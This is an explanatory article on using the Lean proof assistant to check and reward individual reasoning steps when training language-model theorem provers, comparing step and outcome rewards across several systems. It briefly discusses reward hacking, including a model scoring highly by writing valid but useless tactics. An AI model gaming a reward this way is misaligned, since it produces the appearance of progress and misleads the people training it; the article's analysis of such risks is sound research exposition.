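# Lean as a Step-by-Step Checker of Language-Model Reasoning, and the Limits of Formal Checking

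## What does Lean check, and why reward single steps?

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A user states a theorem and writes a proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Mathematicians use it to confirm their results, and software engineers use it to show that a program meets its specification. Much of its usefulness comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good part of graduate school. Taylor also writes that language models now write Lean well enough for mathematicians to verify whole research papers with little programming of their own.

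Researchers have recently also used Lean to provide rewards when training language models. A model writes out intermediate steps as it works on a problem, and developers commonly reward only the final answer. Lean can check each step. How useful those checks are depends on exactly what Lean verifies, which a very small proof is enough to show.

### A proof, line by line

The official tutorial for Lean, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, introduces proofs with a theorem about two arbitrary statements, p and q. A slightly shortened version of its proof runs:

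```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

The first line states the theorem. It assumes that p and q hold and names these assumptions `hp` and `hq`. The sign ∧ means "and", so the claim is "p, and also q and p". The proof follows the word `by`. Each of its three lines is a tactic, a command that turns the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for proving it.

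| Tactic | Goals before | Goals after |
|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | p ∧ (q ∧ p) | p, and separately q ∧ p |
| `exact hp` | p, and separately q ∧ p | q ∧ p |
| `exact And.intro hq hp` | q ∧ p | none |

The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both. The first tactic applies this rule backwards, splitting the goal into two smaller goals, one for each half. The second proves the goal p with the assumption `hp`, which matches it exactly. The third proves the remaining goal from the two assumptions. Other programs can read these goals too. LeanDojo's *Getting Started*, the manual of a toolkit that extracts data from Lean, shows the record for one tactic in an arithmetic proof. The goal is a + b + c = a + c + b before the tactic, and there are "no goals" after it.

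Now suppose the second tactic were `exact hq`. `hq` is a valid proof of q, but the goal is p, so Lean marks that line with an error giving the term, the statement it proves and the statement the goal required. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) makes the general point that correctness in Lean is local to a proof state, so a step can be true mathematics and still fail. If the last line is deleted instead, both remaining tactics run, but Lean reports that the proof is unfinished and lists q ∧ p as the open goal. The error messages therefore distinguish a wrong step from an incomplete proof, and they show where the wrong step is.

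A tactic can also pass Lean's check without helping to complete the proof. In the tutorial's example, the tactic `generalize` replaces the 3 in the goal 2 + 3 = 5 with an arbitrary number x. Lean raises no error, but the new goal, 2 + x = 5 for every x, cannot be proved. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, make the same distinction between a tactic that is sound at its own step and a sequence of tactics that completes the proof.

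### What the kernel decides

Tactics are themselves programs, some of them elaborate, and any user can write new ones. Lean's design avoids having to trust them. While the tactics run, they build up a proof term, which is the entire proof written as one expression. For the theorem above it is short:

```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

This is a function that takes two statements and a proof of each, and returns the three-part proof the theorem requires. Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, a small core program that checks whether the term proves the stated theorem. The guide *What is the kernel?* describes it as the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a faulty tactic may waste the user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

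Lean's kernel checks the proof as a whole. Lean checks each tactic earlier, during elaboration, when it works out what each command means, runs it and logs any errors. The log makes step-by-step rewards possible because it contains usable information even when the proof fails.

### Valid steps and true conclusions

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, written for mathematicians by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, explains that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. This is weaker than showing that the conclusion is true.

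Let p stand for "the firm raised its prices" and q for "the firm lost customers". Given the assumptions `h`, that p implies q, and `hp`, that p is true, the single tactic `exact h hp` proves q. Lean accepts this step even if price rises don't drive customers away or this firm never raised its prices. The step is valid because its conclusion follows from its stated premises, whether or not they are true. But given `h` and `hq`, the assumption that q is true, no tactic will prove p, because the firm may have lost its customers for some other reason. Inferring p from `h` and `hq` is therefore invalid, even if the firm did raise its prices.

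So a valid step can deliver a falsehood when a premise is false, and an invalid step can hit on the truth by luck. Lean tests for validity. In mathematics this comes close to testing for truth, since the premises are mostly theorems that Lean has checked already, or hypotheses that the theorem states openly. A premise about a firm's customers has no such backing. (Whether a formal statement means what its author had in mind is a further question, and the manual for Lean keeps it apart from the question of whether the proof is valid.)

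### Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

Language models reach true conclusions through invalid steps often enough to matter. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that the answer was therefore 6 × 2 = 12.

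An outcome reward scores the final answer or the finished proof as a whole. It gives this solution full marks because twelve is right. A step reward, also called a process reward, scores a single step of the reasoning. It would credit the first multiplication but not the sentence about two days in a day.

How these scores change a model depends on the training method. Much of the work on Lean uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question and each answer receives a reward r. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

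$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, A, is the advantage, which is the number of standard deviations an answer scored above or below the baseline. If one answer out of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

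As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, a side effect of the division is that it gives extra weight to questions on which the answers hardly vary. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question. If only one of them were correct, it would have an advantage of nearly 8, while on a question that the model gets right half the time, each correct answer would have an advantage of 1.

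With an outcome reward, every word of an answer shares one advantage, so training on the face-mask solution would reinforce "there are 2 days in a day" just as strongly as the correct multiplication before it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step rewards, which normalises the scores of all steps across the group. A word's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step in the answer. Take two answers of two steps each, one scoring 1 and 0, the other 1 and 1. The bad second step gets −1.73. The correct first step before it gets −1.15, because its sum includes the later failure, while the same first step in the flawless answer gets +1.15. Training on steps therefore requires a good rule for turning scores into credit as well as accurate scores. Even with this rather blunt rule, the step version did better than the outcome version in the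 *DeepSeekMath* experiments, where a trained model supplied the scores.

### Where the step labels came from

At first, people judged the steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, using school word problems. They had no reliable program for judging intermediate steps, so they showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels. A model that learned from answers alone got 23.5% of final answers wrong, against 22.3% for one that imitated full human solutions, but the answer-only model made more faulty steps in reaching its right answers.

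In May 2023, about six months later, a team at OpenAI repeated the exercise on a far larger scale and with harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used it to train a process reward model, which estimates how good each reasoning step is. They then had a fixed model write many solutions to each test problem and used the process reward model to pick one, but did not use it to train a problem-solver. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of the test problems, a better result than choosing with a model trained on final answers or by majority vote.

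Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two training sets behind that result were not strictly comparable, but a controlled comparison between smaller models came out the same way. They attribute the advantage of step labels to the difficulty of locating mistakes. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so learning that a solution is wrong provides little information, much less than learning where it went wrong. They attribute the near-tie in the DeepMind study to scale, since in their own data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

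The labels took a lot of work to collect. Lightman and colleagues gathered more than a million and kept 800,000. They first tested every labeller on 30 trial questions, then included control questions throughout to catch those whose quality slipped. Even so, *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the annotations in the resulting dataset, PRM800K, are wrong. People who can label school mathematics may not be able to label a research proof.

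One cheaper substitute is to estimate the labels by sampling. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a program that has a model continue many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A high score does not show that the step is valid, because a model may recover from a bad step, as the face-mask example shows. The method also needs a known final answer, which a proof does not have.

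The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's development, lists their reasons: in general reasoning, steps are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and a trained judge invites reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward to score highly without doing what people wanted. The project relied instead on fixed rules for checking answers and format.

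Lean addresses each of these objections, at least in mathematics. A tactic is a natural unit for a step. Lean computes whether it is sound without human labour, even in proofs that few people could grade. Persuasive wording can't get a badly argued step accepted. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the phrase "checked rather than predicted" to sum up the appeal of programmatic checks in general over a trained judge. But Lean can check only what is written in Lean, and models do most of their reasoning in ordinary language.

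### Three ways to use Lean's verdicts

Researchers have dealt with that catch in three ways.

The most direct approach is for the model to write Lean itself. Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system with Lean and reinforcement learning, and Kim and Yun apply the idea to single steps. They split each attempted proof into tactics, use Lean to check the whole proof and locate the first error, and feed both results into GRPO. Nothing needs translating, so each verdict applies to exactly what the model wrote. However, this trains the model to write formal proofs, which may not improve its reasoning in prose.

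Alternatively, the model writes prose and a second model translates each step into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) works this way. For instance, when a solution rewrites one inequality as another, the translator states the old inequality as a premise and the new one as the goal, and an automatic prover searches for a proof. Each step has one of four outcomes: it needed no check, the translation failed, the prover found a proof, or the prover found none. Failure to find a proof is weak evidence of a mistake, because a sound step can go unproved if the translation is bad or the prover runs out of attempts. *Safe* uses the results to choose among finished answers. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses formal checks of single steps as rewards during training with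 GRPO.

The remaining option is to run Lean beforehand, to label training data. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) have a model write proofs in which every sentence is paired with Lean code. Lean checks the code, and the result becomes the sentence's label. They obtained 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators, and trained a checker that reads only the prose. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) follows a similar plan using the proof assistant Isabelle and Z3, an automatic program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. A checker of this kind can read arguments that nobody has formalised, but it is again a trained model making predictions, and those predictions don't have Lean's reliability even though Lean produced the training labels.

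## How does Lean score each step of a formal proof?

An outcome reward for a Lean proof already depends on every step, because Lean accepts a proof only if all its steps are valid. A formal proof therefore cannot earn full marks by reaching a true conclusion through a false sentence, as the face-mask solution did. However, the outcome reward treats all failures alike. A proof of twenty tactics that goes wrong at the last one scores the same zero as a proof that goes wrong at the first, and training discourages every tactic in both. Step rewards are meant to make better use of these failed proofs.

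Kim and Yun convert the errors that Lean logs for a failed proof into a numerical score for each tactic.

### From error log to score

The model writes a complete proof without feedback from Lean. Lean then runs the proof, and Kim and Yun check whether the whole proof passed and which tactics have errors attached to them. Lean stores the proof as a tree because a tactic can contain other tactics. For example, a `have` line states an intermediate fact and contains the tactics that prove it. Kim and Yun flatten the tree into a list by sorting the tactics by their starting position in the text, which is also the order in which the model wrote them.

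Each tactic $T_k$ then receives a score:

$$\varphi(T_k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof}\\ d_1=-0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } T_k \text{ comes before the first error}\\ d_2=-0.10 & \text{if the proof fails and } T_k \text{ is at or after the first error}\end{cases}$$

The last line contains a rule called first-error propagation, which counts every tactic after the first failed one as failed too, regardless of what Lean logged about it. Suppose again that the second tactic in the proof of p ∧ (q ∧ p) from the previous section is `exact hq`, which proves the wrong statement. The first tactic, `apply And.intro`, scores −0.05, and the second scores −0.10. The third tactic also scores −0.10, although it correctly proves the other half of the claim, q ∧ p, which does not depend on the first half.

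Kim and Yun justify the rule by how a language model writes rather than by the logic of the proof. A model produces text from left to right, and each piece depends on what came before, so anything written after an error continues an invalid proof. If the model had written the correct `exact hp` and left out the third line, neither of its two tactics would contain an error, and both would score −0.05.

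Next, the scores have to become advantages. The outcome advantage is the usual one in GRPO, and it applies to every token of the proof (tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model writes). For the step advantage, Kim and Yun subtract the share of proofs in the group that succeeded:

$$A_{\text{step}}(T_k)=\varphi(T_k)-\mathrm{mean}(g_1,\dots,g_G)$$

Here g is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. They add this step advantage to the outcome advantage only on the first token of each tactic. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it is where the model chooses which kind of tactic to use.

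### A worked example

Suppose a model writes eight proofs of one theorem and Lean accepts two. The baseline is then 0.25.

| Where the tactic stands | Outcome advantage, on every token | Step advantage, on the first token | Total on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | +1.73 | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 | −0.88 |
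| In a rejected proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 | −0.93 |

Training still discourages the valid steps of a failed proof, but slightly less than the faulty ones. The difference is 0.05, applied only to the first token of each tactic. Most of the step advantage in this example repeats the outcome reward's penalty for the failed proof, adding weight to that first token.

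The baseline penalizes failure more heavily on an easy theorem, as Kim and Yun intend. If six of the eight proofs had passed, valid and faulty steps in the two rejected proofs would have advantages of −0.80 and −0.85, on top of an outcome advantage of −1.73. The gap would still be 0.05.

That gap matters most when every proof in the group fails. The outcome advantages are then zero, but the step advantages are −0.05 for valid tactics and −0.10 for faulty ones. Training therefore discourages both kinds of tactic, but it discourages faulty ones twice as strongly, so the model still gets some guidance from a theorem it cannot yet prove.

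This doesn't quite fit the theory that Kim and Yun offer for their scores. Their ideal measure of a partial proof is the probability that the model will complete it successfully. Under their assumptions, this probability rises with each error-free tactic and drops to zero at the first error, so a reward that followed it exactly would be positive for the valid steps of a failed proof. The scores they use keep the same order (accepted proofs first, then valid steps in failed proofs, then everything else), but they are negative for valid steps in failed proofs. Kim and Yun don't claim that training on these scores is guaranteed to produce the best possible prover. There is a practical reason to keep the scores for such steps negative, though, because a model could otherwise earn a positive advantage by writing harmless tactics that never finish a proof.

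### How much the step scores help

Kim and Yun tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a further-trained version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They drew 10,000 training samples from a collection of 3.26 million proofs, had the model write four proofs per theorem, and allowed Lean 15 seconds to check each proof. Training took less than a day on four graphics processors. The scoring required almost no extra computation, since Lean had to check the proofs anyway.

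They measured the results on two standard sets of theorems. The test half of MiniF2F has 244 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions, and the test part of ProofNet has 186 from undergraduate textbooks. A problem counts as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts passes Lean. With 64 attempts, the percentages solved, with their standard deviations, were:

| Model and training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
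|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, no further training | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| with outcome reward only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| with step reward only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| with both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, no further training | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0.0 |
| with outcome reward only | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| with step reward only | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
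| with both | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The best result is STP-Lean's rise from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, or about six more problems. Outcome rewards alone account for nearly half of that rise, so the step scores contribute about three problems. The same model did not improve on ProofNet. The differences between the two-reward and outcome-only versions of the DeepSeek model are about as large as the spreads in the results.

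Across all eight comparisons, including those with 32 attempts, the combined reward beat the outcome reward in seven and tied in one. But the eight comparisons come from only two pairs of trained models. Kim and Yun took every result from the final checkpoint of a run and report no repeated runs, so the spreads probably reflect random variation in sampling proofs but not in training.

In further experiments, all on STP-Lean, dropping first-error propagation lowered the MiniF2F result from 59.2% to 58.2% and the ProofNet result from 19.0% to 18.3%. Moving the step advantage away from the first token lowered the MiniF2F result more, to 57.8% when it was spread over all the tokens of a tactic and to 57.5% when it was placed on the last token. Removing the baseline gave 57.4%. Summing the rewards of later steps, much as *DeepSeekMath* did, gave 57.5% and made training less stable. All of these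 variants except the one without first-error propagation did slightly worse than the plain outcome reward, which scored 57.9%. Lean's step verdicts were the same in every variant, so the verdicts alone do not produce the improvement. If the test scores also guided the choice of recipe, the best figure somewhat overstates how well the method works.

In one variant, Kim and Yun set d1 and d2 to the same value, −0.10, which removes any distinction between valid and faulty steps. Every tactic in a failed proof then gets the same score, so the "step" reward becomes an outcome reward with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. This version solved 58.7% of MiniF2F with 64 attempts, within the noise of the full method, and with 32 attempts it beat the full method, 57.7% to 57.1%. On ProofNet it was about a percentage point worse. So on MiniF2F, much of the gain may come from emphasising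 the choice of tactic, with Lean's checks of individual steps adding little. The ProofNet results are better evidence that these checks help, though the difference is about two problems.

The time limit also affects what the model learns. With a limit of 5 seconds per proof, Lean timed out on many fairly simple proofs, and the results were the worst of the four limits tried. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, which Kim and Yun attribute to a bias towards short proofs. A proof that times out scores zero both as a whole and on each tactic. As written, the formula then gives its tactics a step advantage of −0.25 in the example above, a slightly smaller penalty than the −0.30 for valid tactics in a proof that Lean had time to reject.

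Kim and Yun also describe a failure that no choice of d1 and d2 would fix. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. `omega` cannot handle an unknown function, so it failed and received the penalty for errors. The nine earlier substitutions led nowhere, but they did not receive that penalty because they were valid. Lean can identify the line where a proof fails, but the bad decision may have come much earlier.

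### Comparing tactics from the same position

Another way to score a step is to compare it with others the model could have taken at the same point. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train LeanListener. The system starts from ReProver, an existing model that looks up relevant theorems in a library and proposes the next tactic. At each position in a human-written proof, the model suggests eight tactics and Lean tries them all. If the human's tactic is not among them, the researchers add it as a ninth.

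An invalid tactic scores 0. A valid one scores according to how many goals are open before and after it:

$$R=2\ln\left(1+e^{(\text{goals before}-\text{goals after})/2}\right)$$

A tactic that closes one goal scores about 1.95, one that leaves the number of goals unchanged scores 1.39, and one that splits a goal in two scores 0.95. GRPO then compares the tactics proposed at the same position. If four of the eight are invalid, three leave the number of goals unchanged and one closes a goal, their advantages are about −0.98, +0.80 and +1.51, respectively. Valid tactics are therefore reinforced, which never happens in a failed proof under Kim and Yun's method, and the researchers can score a tactic without waiting for a complete proof.

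But counting goals is a crude measure of progress, and the formula ranks the examples from the previous section in the wrong order. `apply And.intro` is the right way to begin proving p ∧ (q ∧ p), but it turns one goal into two and scores 0.95. `generalize`, which made the goal 2 + 3 = 5 unprovable, replaces one goal with another and scores 1.39.

The results fit that worry. After training, 51.0% of the model's top eight suggestions were valid, up from 40.8%, and the share of positions with no valid suggestion fell from 12.7% to 7.4%. But the share of theorems it proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%. Rajaee and colleagues also tried training on pairs of valid and invalid tactics, without counting goals. When they kept updating the pairs with the current model's suggestions, the share of valid tactics rose to 44.8%, but the share of theorems proved fell to about 50 or 51%. They suspect this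 training favoured longer tactics that were not necessarily useful.

Making steps valid seems to be a different task from making them useful. The gain in validity did make proving faster, because the search wasted less time on tactics that Lean would reject. LeanListener needed up to 20% less time to prove a given number of theorems, and its proofs tended to be shorter. It did best on theorems that need only one step and failed on more of the others, as one would expect from a reward calculated one step ahead.

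### Giving the model Lean's messages

Lean's error messages can also help without a step reward, because the model can read them. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a prover that writes a first proof in the middle of its reasoning, sends it to Lean, receives the result and then revises. In one example, Lean reports that a line supplies the fact that y is nonzero as a real number, but the theorem it uses requires that fact about y as a rational number. The model removes the unnecessary conversion, and the second attempt passes. This repair undercuts the assumption behind first-error propagation that a proof containing an error is beyond repair.

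The reward was a score for whether the proof compiled, plus a smaller score for correct formatting. Ji and colleagues excluded the text of Lean's messages from what the model was trained to produce, so that it would learn only to respond to them. The method raised the MiniF2F result of a 7-billion-parameter version of the prover Kimina at 32 attempts from 63.1% to 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for reinforcement learning without the messages. A stronger starting model, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, improved only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

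Ji and colleagues then tried more detailed rewards based on the same record of tactics that Kim and Yun used. One was based on the number of tactics, another favoured powerful automatic tactics over elementary ones, and a third measured how many goals each tactic closed. These gave 69.2%, 68.0% and 67.2% respectively, compared with 68.4% for the simple reward. On 244 problems, that means two more, one fewer and three fewer, which is hardly evidence in either direction. The experiment also doesn't directly test Kim and Yun's idea, because Ji and colleagues added the detailed scores only to proofs that had already succeeded. Failed proofs, where step scores would add new information, still received a single penalty for the whole proof. Ji and colleagues regard the question as open.

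### What the leading provers of 2025 reward

The systems with the best-known results of 2025 used Lean heavily during training, but none of them rewarded a model just for writing valid tactics.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to working step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that takes the current goals as input and outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how much of the proof remains. A search program runs the tactics in Lean, gets the resulting goals, and explores mainly the promising branches. AlphaProof's search resembles that of the game-playing program AlphaZero, with tactics in place of moves.

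Each tactic receives a reward of −1, whether it is brilliant or trivial. The model is trained to maximise the sum of these rewards up to the end of the proof, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. In the three-tactic proof of p ∧ (q ∧ p), the first tactic receives −1 and leaves two goals that each take one more tactic, so the total is −2, where a plain sum would give −3. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the model to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The two branches are also independent, so an error in one does not cause correct work in the other to be marked wrong, whereas it would under first-error propagation.

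Lean's check of each tactic is used here to filter the search. If Lean rejects a tactic, the search discards it and continues from the same position without a penalty. The model learns only from completed proofs and disproofs. One part learns to predict the tactics they contain, and the other learns to predict the number of steps remaining. Kim and Yun do nearly the reverse, looking for extra information in failed attempts.

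AlphaProof could discard its failures because it had so many problems to train on. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Even a mistranslated statement was usable, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. The main training took about 80,000 days of computing on Google's specialised chips. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof then trained further on hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two or three days of this extra training.

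The other leading systems write longer stretches of proof at a time and organise them around lemmas, which are intermediate results with their own statements and proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had a general language model draft a plan for each hard theorem. The plan is a Lean proof made of `have` lines, each ending in `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts temporarily in place of a proof. A smaller prover then tried to fill these gaps one at a time. When it had filled them all, the researchers joined the pieces into a complete proof, added the general model's written reasoning, and used the result as training data. They collected hundreds of such examples, all for theorems that the small prover could not prove in one go.

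Ren and colleagues also used the gaps as training problems, turning each one into a theorem of its own, once with the earlier lemmas as assumptions and once without them. This gave the prover problems it could solve when every attempt at the original theorem would have failed. The final stage used GRPO with 32 attempts per theorem, and the reward was again 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other. The model's proofs often strayed from the plan it had just written, so early in training the researchers also penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, particularly on theorems that need many steps. The penalty was based on whether the lemmas appeared in the proof, and it gave no partial credit for proving some of them.

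ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) follows a similar pattern, in which the model must first write its lemmas as separate items and then prove the main theorem from them. It receives a reward of 1 if it proves the theorem and 0 otherwise, and a format penalty encourages it to write lemmas. The lemmas help mostly when the system is working on a new problem. Lean can check each one separately, so a failed attempt at the theorem may still produce several proved lemmas, which the system stores and uses in later attempts. Together with a separate geometry program, it proved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad.

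Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), made this exchange with Lean part of training. The model submits one lemma at a time, keeps those that pass, searches the library for useful theorems and runs small calculations. The reward is still +1 for a finished proof and −1 otherwise, with nothing for individual lemmas. During training, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of calls to Lean and the other tools fell from about 15 to 10 per attempt, although the reward did not measure the model's steps. The complete system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 undergraduate competition problems. The first *Seed-Prover* had solved about half of them, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 problems.

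These figures show that a prover can become very strong when it is trained with a reward for whole proofs. They are not enough to determine which reward is best, because the systems also differ in size, data and computing time.

### Tactic, lemma or whole proof?

Critics of rewarding whole proofs usually object that success on hard theorems is rare. The leading systems address this mainly by choosing which problems to train on. *Seed-Prover* left out theorems that the model already proved in more than a quarter of its attempts, and generated easier variants of harder ones. Ji and colleagues kept theorems with success rates between one in eight and one in two. AlphaProof prioritized problems that it solved on some attempts but not others. As a result, most groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, which methods like GRPO need. Selecting problems this way provides much of the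 training signal that step rewards are meant to supply, and the reward remains as hard to exploit as before because a model gets no reward for valid steps that lead nowhere.

Selection also has limits. Ji and colleagues found that as problems got harder, fewer fell into the useful range, and they think this explains the small gain on their stronger model. Step scores should help most in that situation, where there are many failures and few successes. Kim and Yun trained small models on modest hardware and did not try the method on a leading prover, so how well it would work at that scale is unknown.

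A model can also be rewarded for proving lemmas. Proving a lemma is a complete task, so it can earn an ordinary outcome reward, and the lemma remains proved even if the larger proof fails. A tactic, by contrast, makes sense only at one position in one proof, and Lean's acceptance of it is weak evidence that the proof is closer to completion. *Seed-Prover* argues that working tactic by tactic is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. *Seed-Prover 1.5* adds that such provers consult Lean too often, while provers that write the whole proof at once consult it too rarely. AlphaProof is a strong counterexample to the criticism of tactic-by-tactic proving, but it needed a search program and a learned estimate of how much of the proof remained to guide its choice of tactics.

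Current evidence suggests that the whole proof is the best unit to reward and the lemma is the best unit for dividing the work. Tactics are useful for search and for locating errors that the model can then correct, but rewarding individual tactics has helped models solve only a few more problems on a benchmark.

Rewarding lemmas directly has the same problem as rewarding tactics, because a lemma can be true but useless. For its hardest problems, *Seed-Prover* proposes thousands of conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. It then discards any proved conjecture that has a very short proof or that a language model rates as irrelevant. The useful lemmas were often ones that the system had rarely managed to prove.

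*Seed-Prover 1.5* trains one of its models on the quality of lemmas. This model writes only the plan, which consists of the statements of the lemmas and a proof of the theorem that relies on them. The plan earns +1 if it contains at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and scores 0.7 or more with a language-model judge, and −1 otherwise. Lean confirms that the theorem follows if the lemmas hold. Language models reasoning in prose judge whether the lemmas hold and whether they are easier than the theorem, because the developers found this a more efficient way to refute bad lemmas than using a formal prover. The judge can be wrong, and if it accepts a false lemma, the error shows up only later, when the prover fails to prove the lemma or disproves it.

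## How can a step written in ordinary language be checked in Lean?

The provers in the previous section write Lean themselves. A solution in prose must first be translated into Lean, and the check is only as reliable as the translation. *Safe* (Liu et al., June 2025) helps choose among five solutions to each problem by translating their steps into Lean and checking them.

### One step, from prose to proof

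In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the task is to find its original price. A model's solution includes the step "the original price of the shirt was $36".

*Safe* first uses a language model to split the solution into steps, guided by examples from PRM800K. The model is instructed not to change the text, even where the text is wrong. If the model's output is unusable, a simple rule splits the solution at full stops and line breaks instead. This rule can mistake a decimal point, such as the one in 14.40, for the end of a sentence.

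GPT-4o then does the translation. It reads the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question, and writes a small theorem that would support the step. With shorter names, the theorem for the shirt and its proof are:

```
theorem shirt (sale orig : ℝ)
    (h₀ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * orig) :
    orig = 36 := by
  rw [h₀] at h₁
  ring_nf at h₁
  linarith
```

The premises `h₀` and `h₁` state two facts the solution already has, the sale price and that it is 40% of the original price. The conclusion is the step being checked. GPT-4o writes only the statement and leaves `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean checks whether the statement is well formed, and GPT-4o gets up to three tries to write one that is.

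A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, writes up to 16 complete attempts at the proof, and Lean checks them. In the proof above, `rw` replaces the sale price in `h₁` with 14.40, `ring_nf` simplifies the resulting equation, and `linarith` solves it.

This theorem tests one inference, using the earlier results as premises. Suppose the solution had confused 60% off with 60% of the price. The second premise would then be `sale = 0.6 * orig`, and the step would conclude that the shirt originally cost 24 dollars. Lean would accept the step because the conclusion follows from the premises. *Safe* can catch the mistake only if it also translates and checks the earlier step that introduced it.

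A calculator could handle the shirt. Lean can also express general claims that no amount of calculation would settle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a solution needs to know when a certain denominator is zero. After factoring, the theorem is that for every real number x,

$$|x+4|\,|x-1| + |x+4|\,|x+5| = 0 \iff x+4=0.$$

Trying values of x one at a time would never establish this, but the prover found a proof.

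### Why "not proved" does not mean "wrong"

*Safe* assigns its four outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | When *Safe* records it |
|---|---|
| No check needed | GPT-4o decides that the step only repeats, summarises or says something obvious |
| Translation failed | GPT-4o produces no well-formed statement, or the step is too hard to express in Lean |
| Proved | The prover finds a proof that Lean accepts |
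| Not proved | The statement is well formed, but every proof attempt fails |

GPT-4o's instructions limit the first outcome by requiring a theorem for every numerical operation, however simple.

A bad translation can leave a sound step unproved. Without `h₁`, for example, the shirt theorem would be false, because not everything on sale for 14.40 dollars once cost 36. Even with a good translation, 16 failed attempts don't show that no proof exists.

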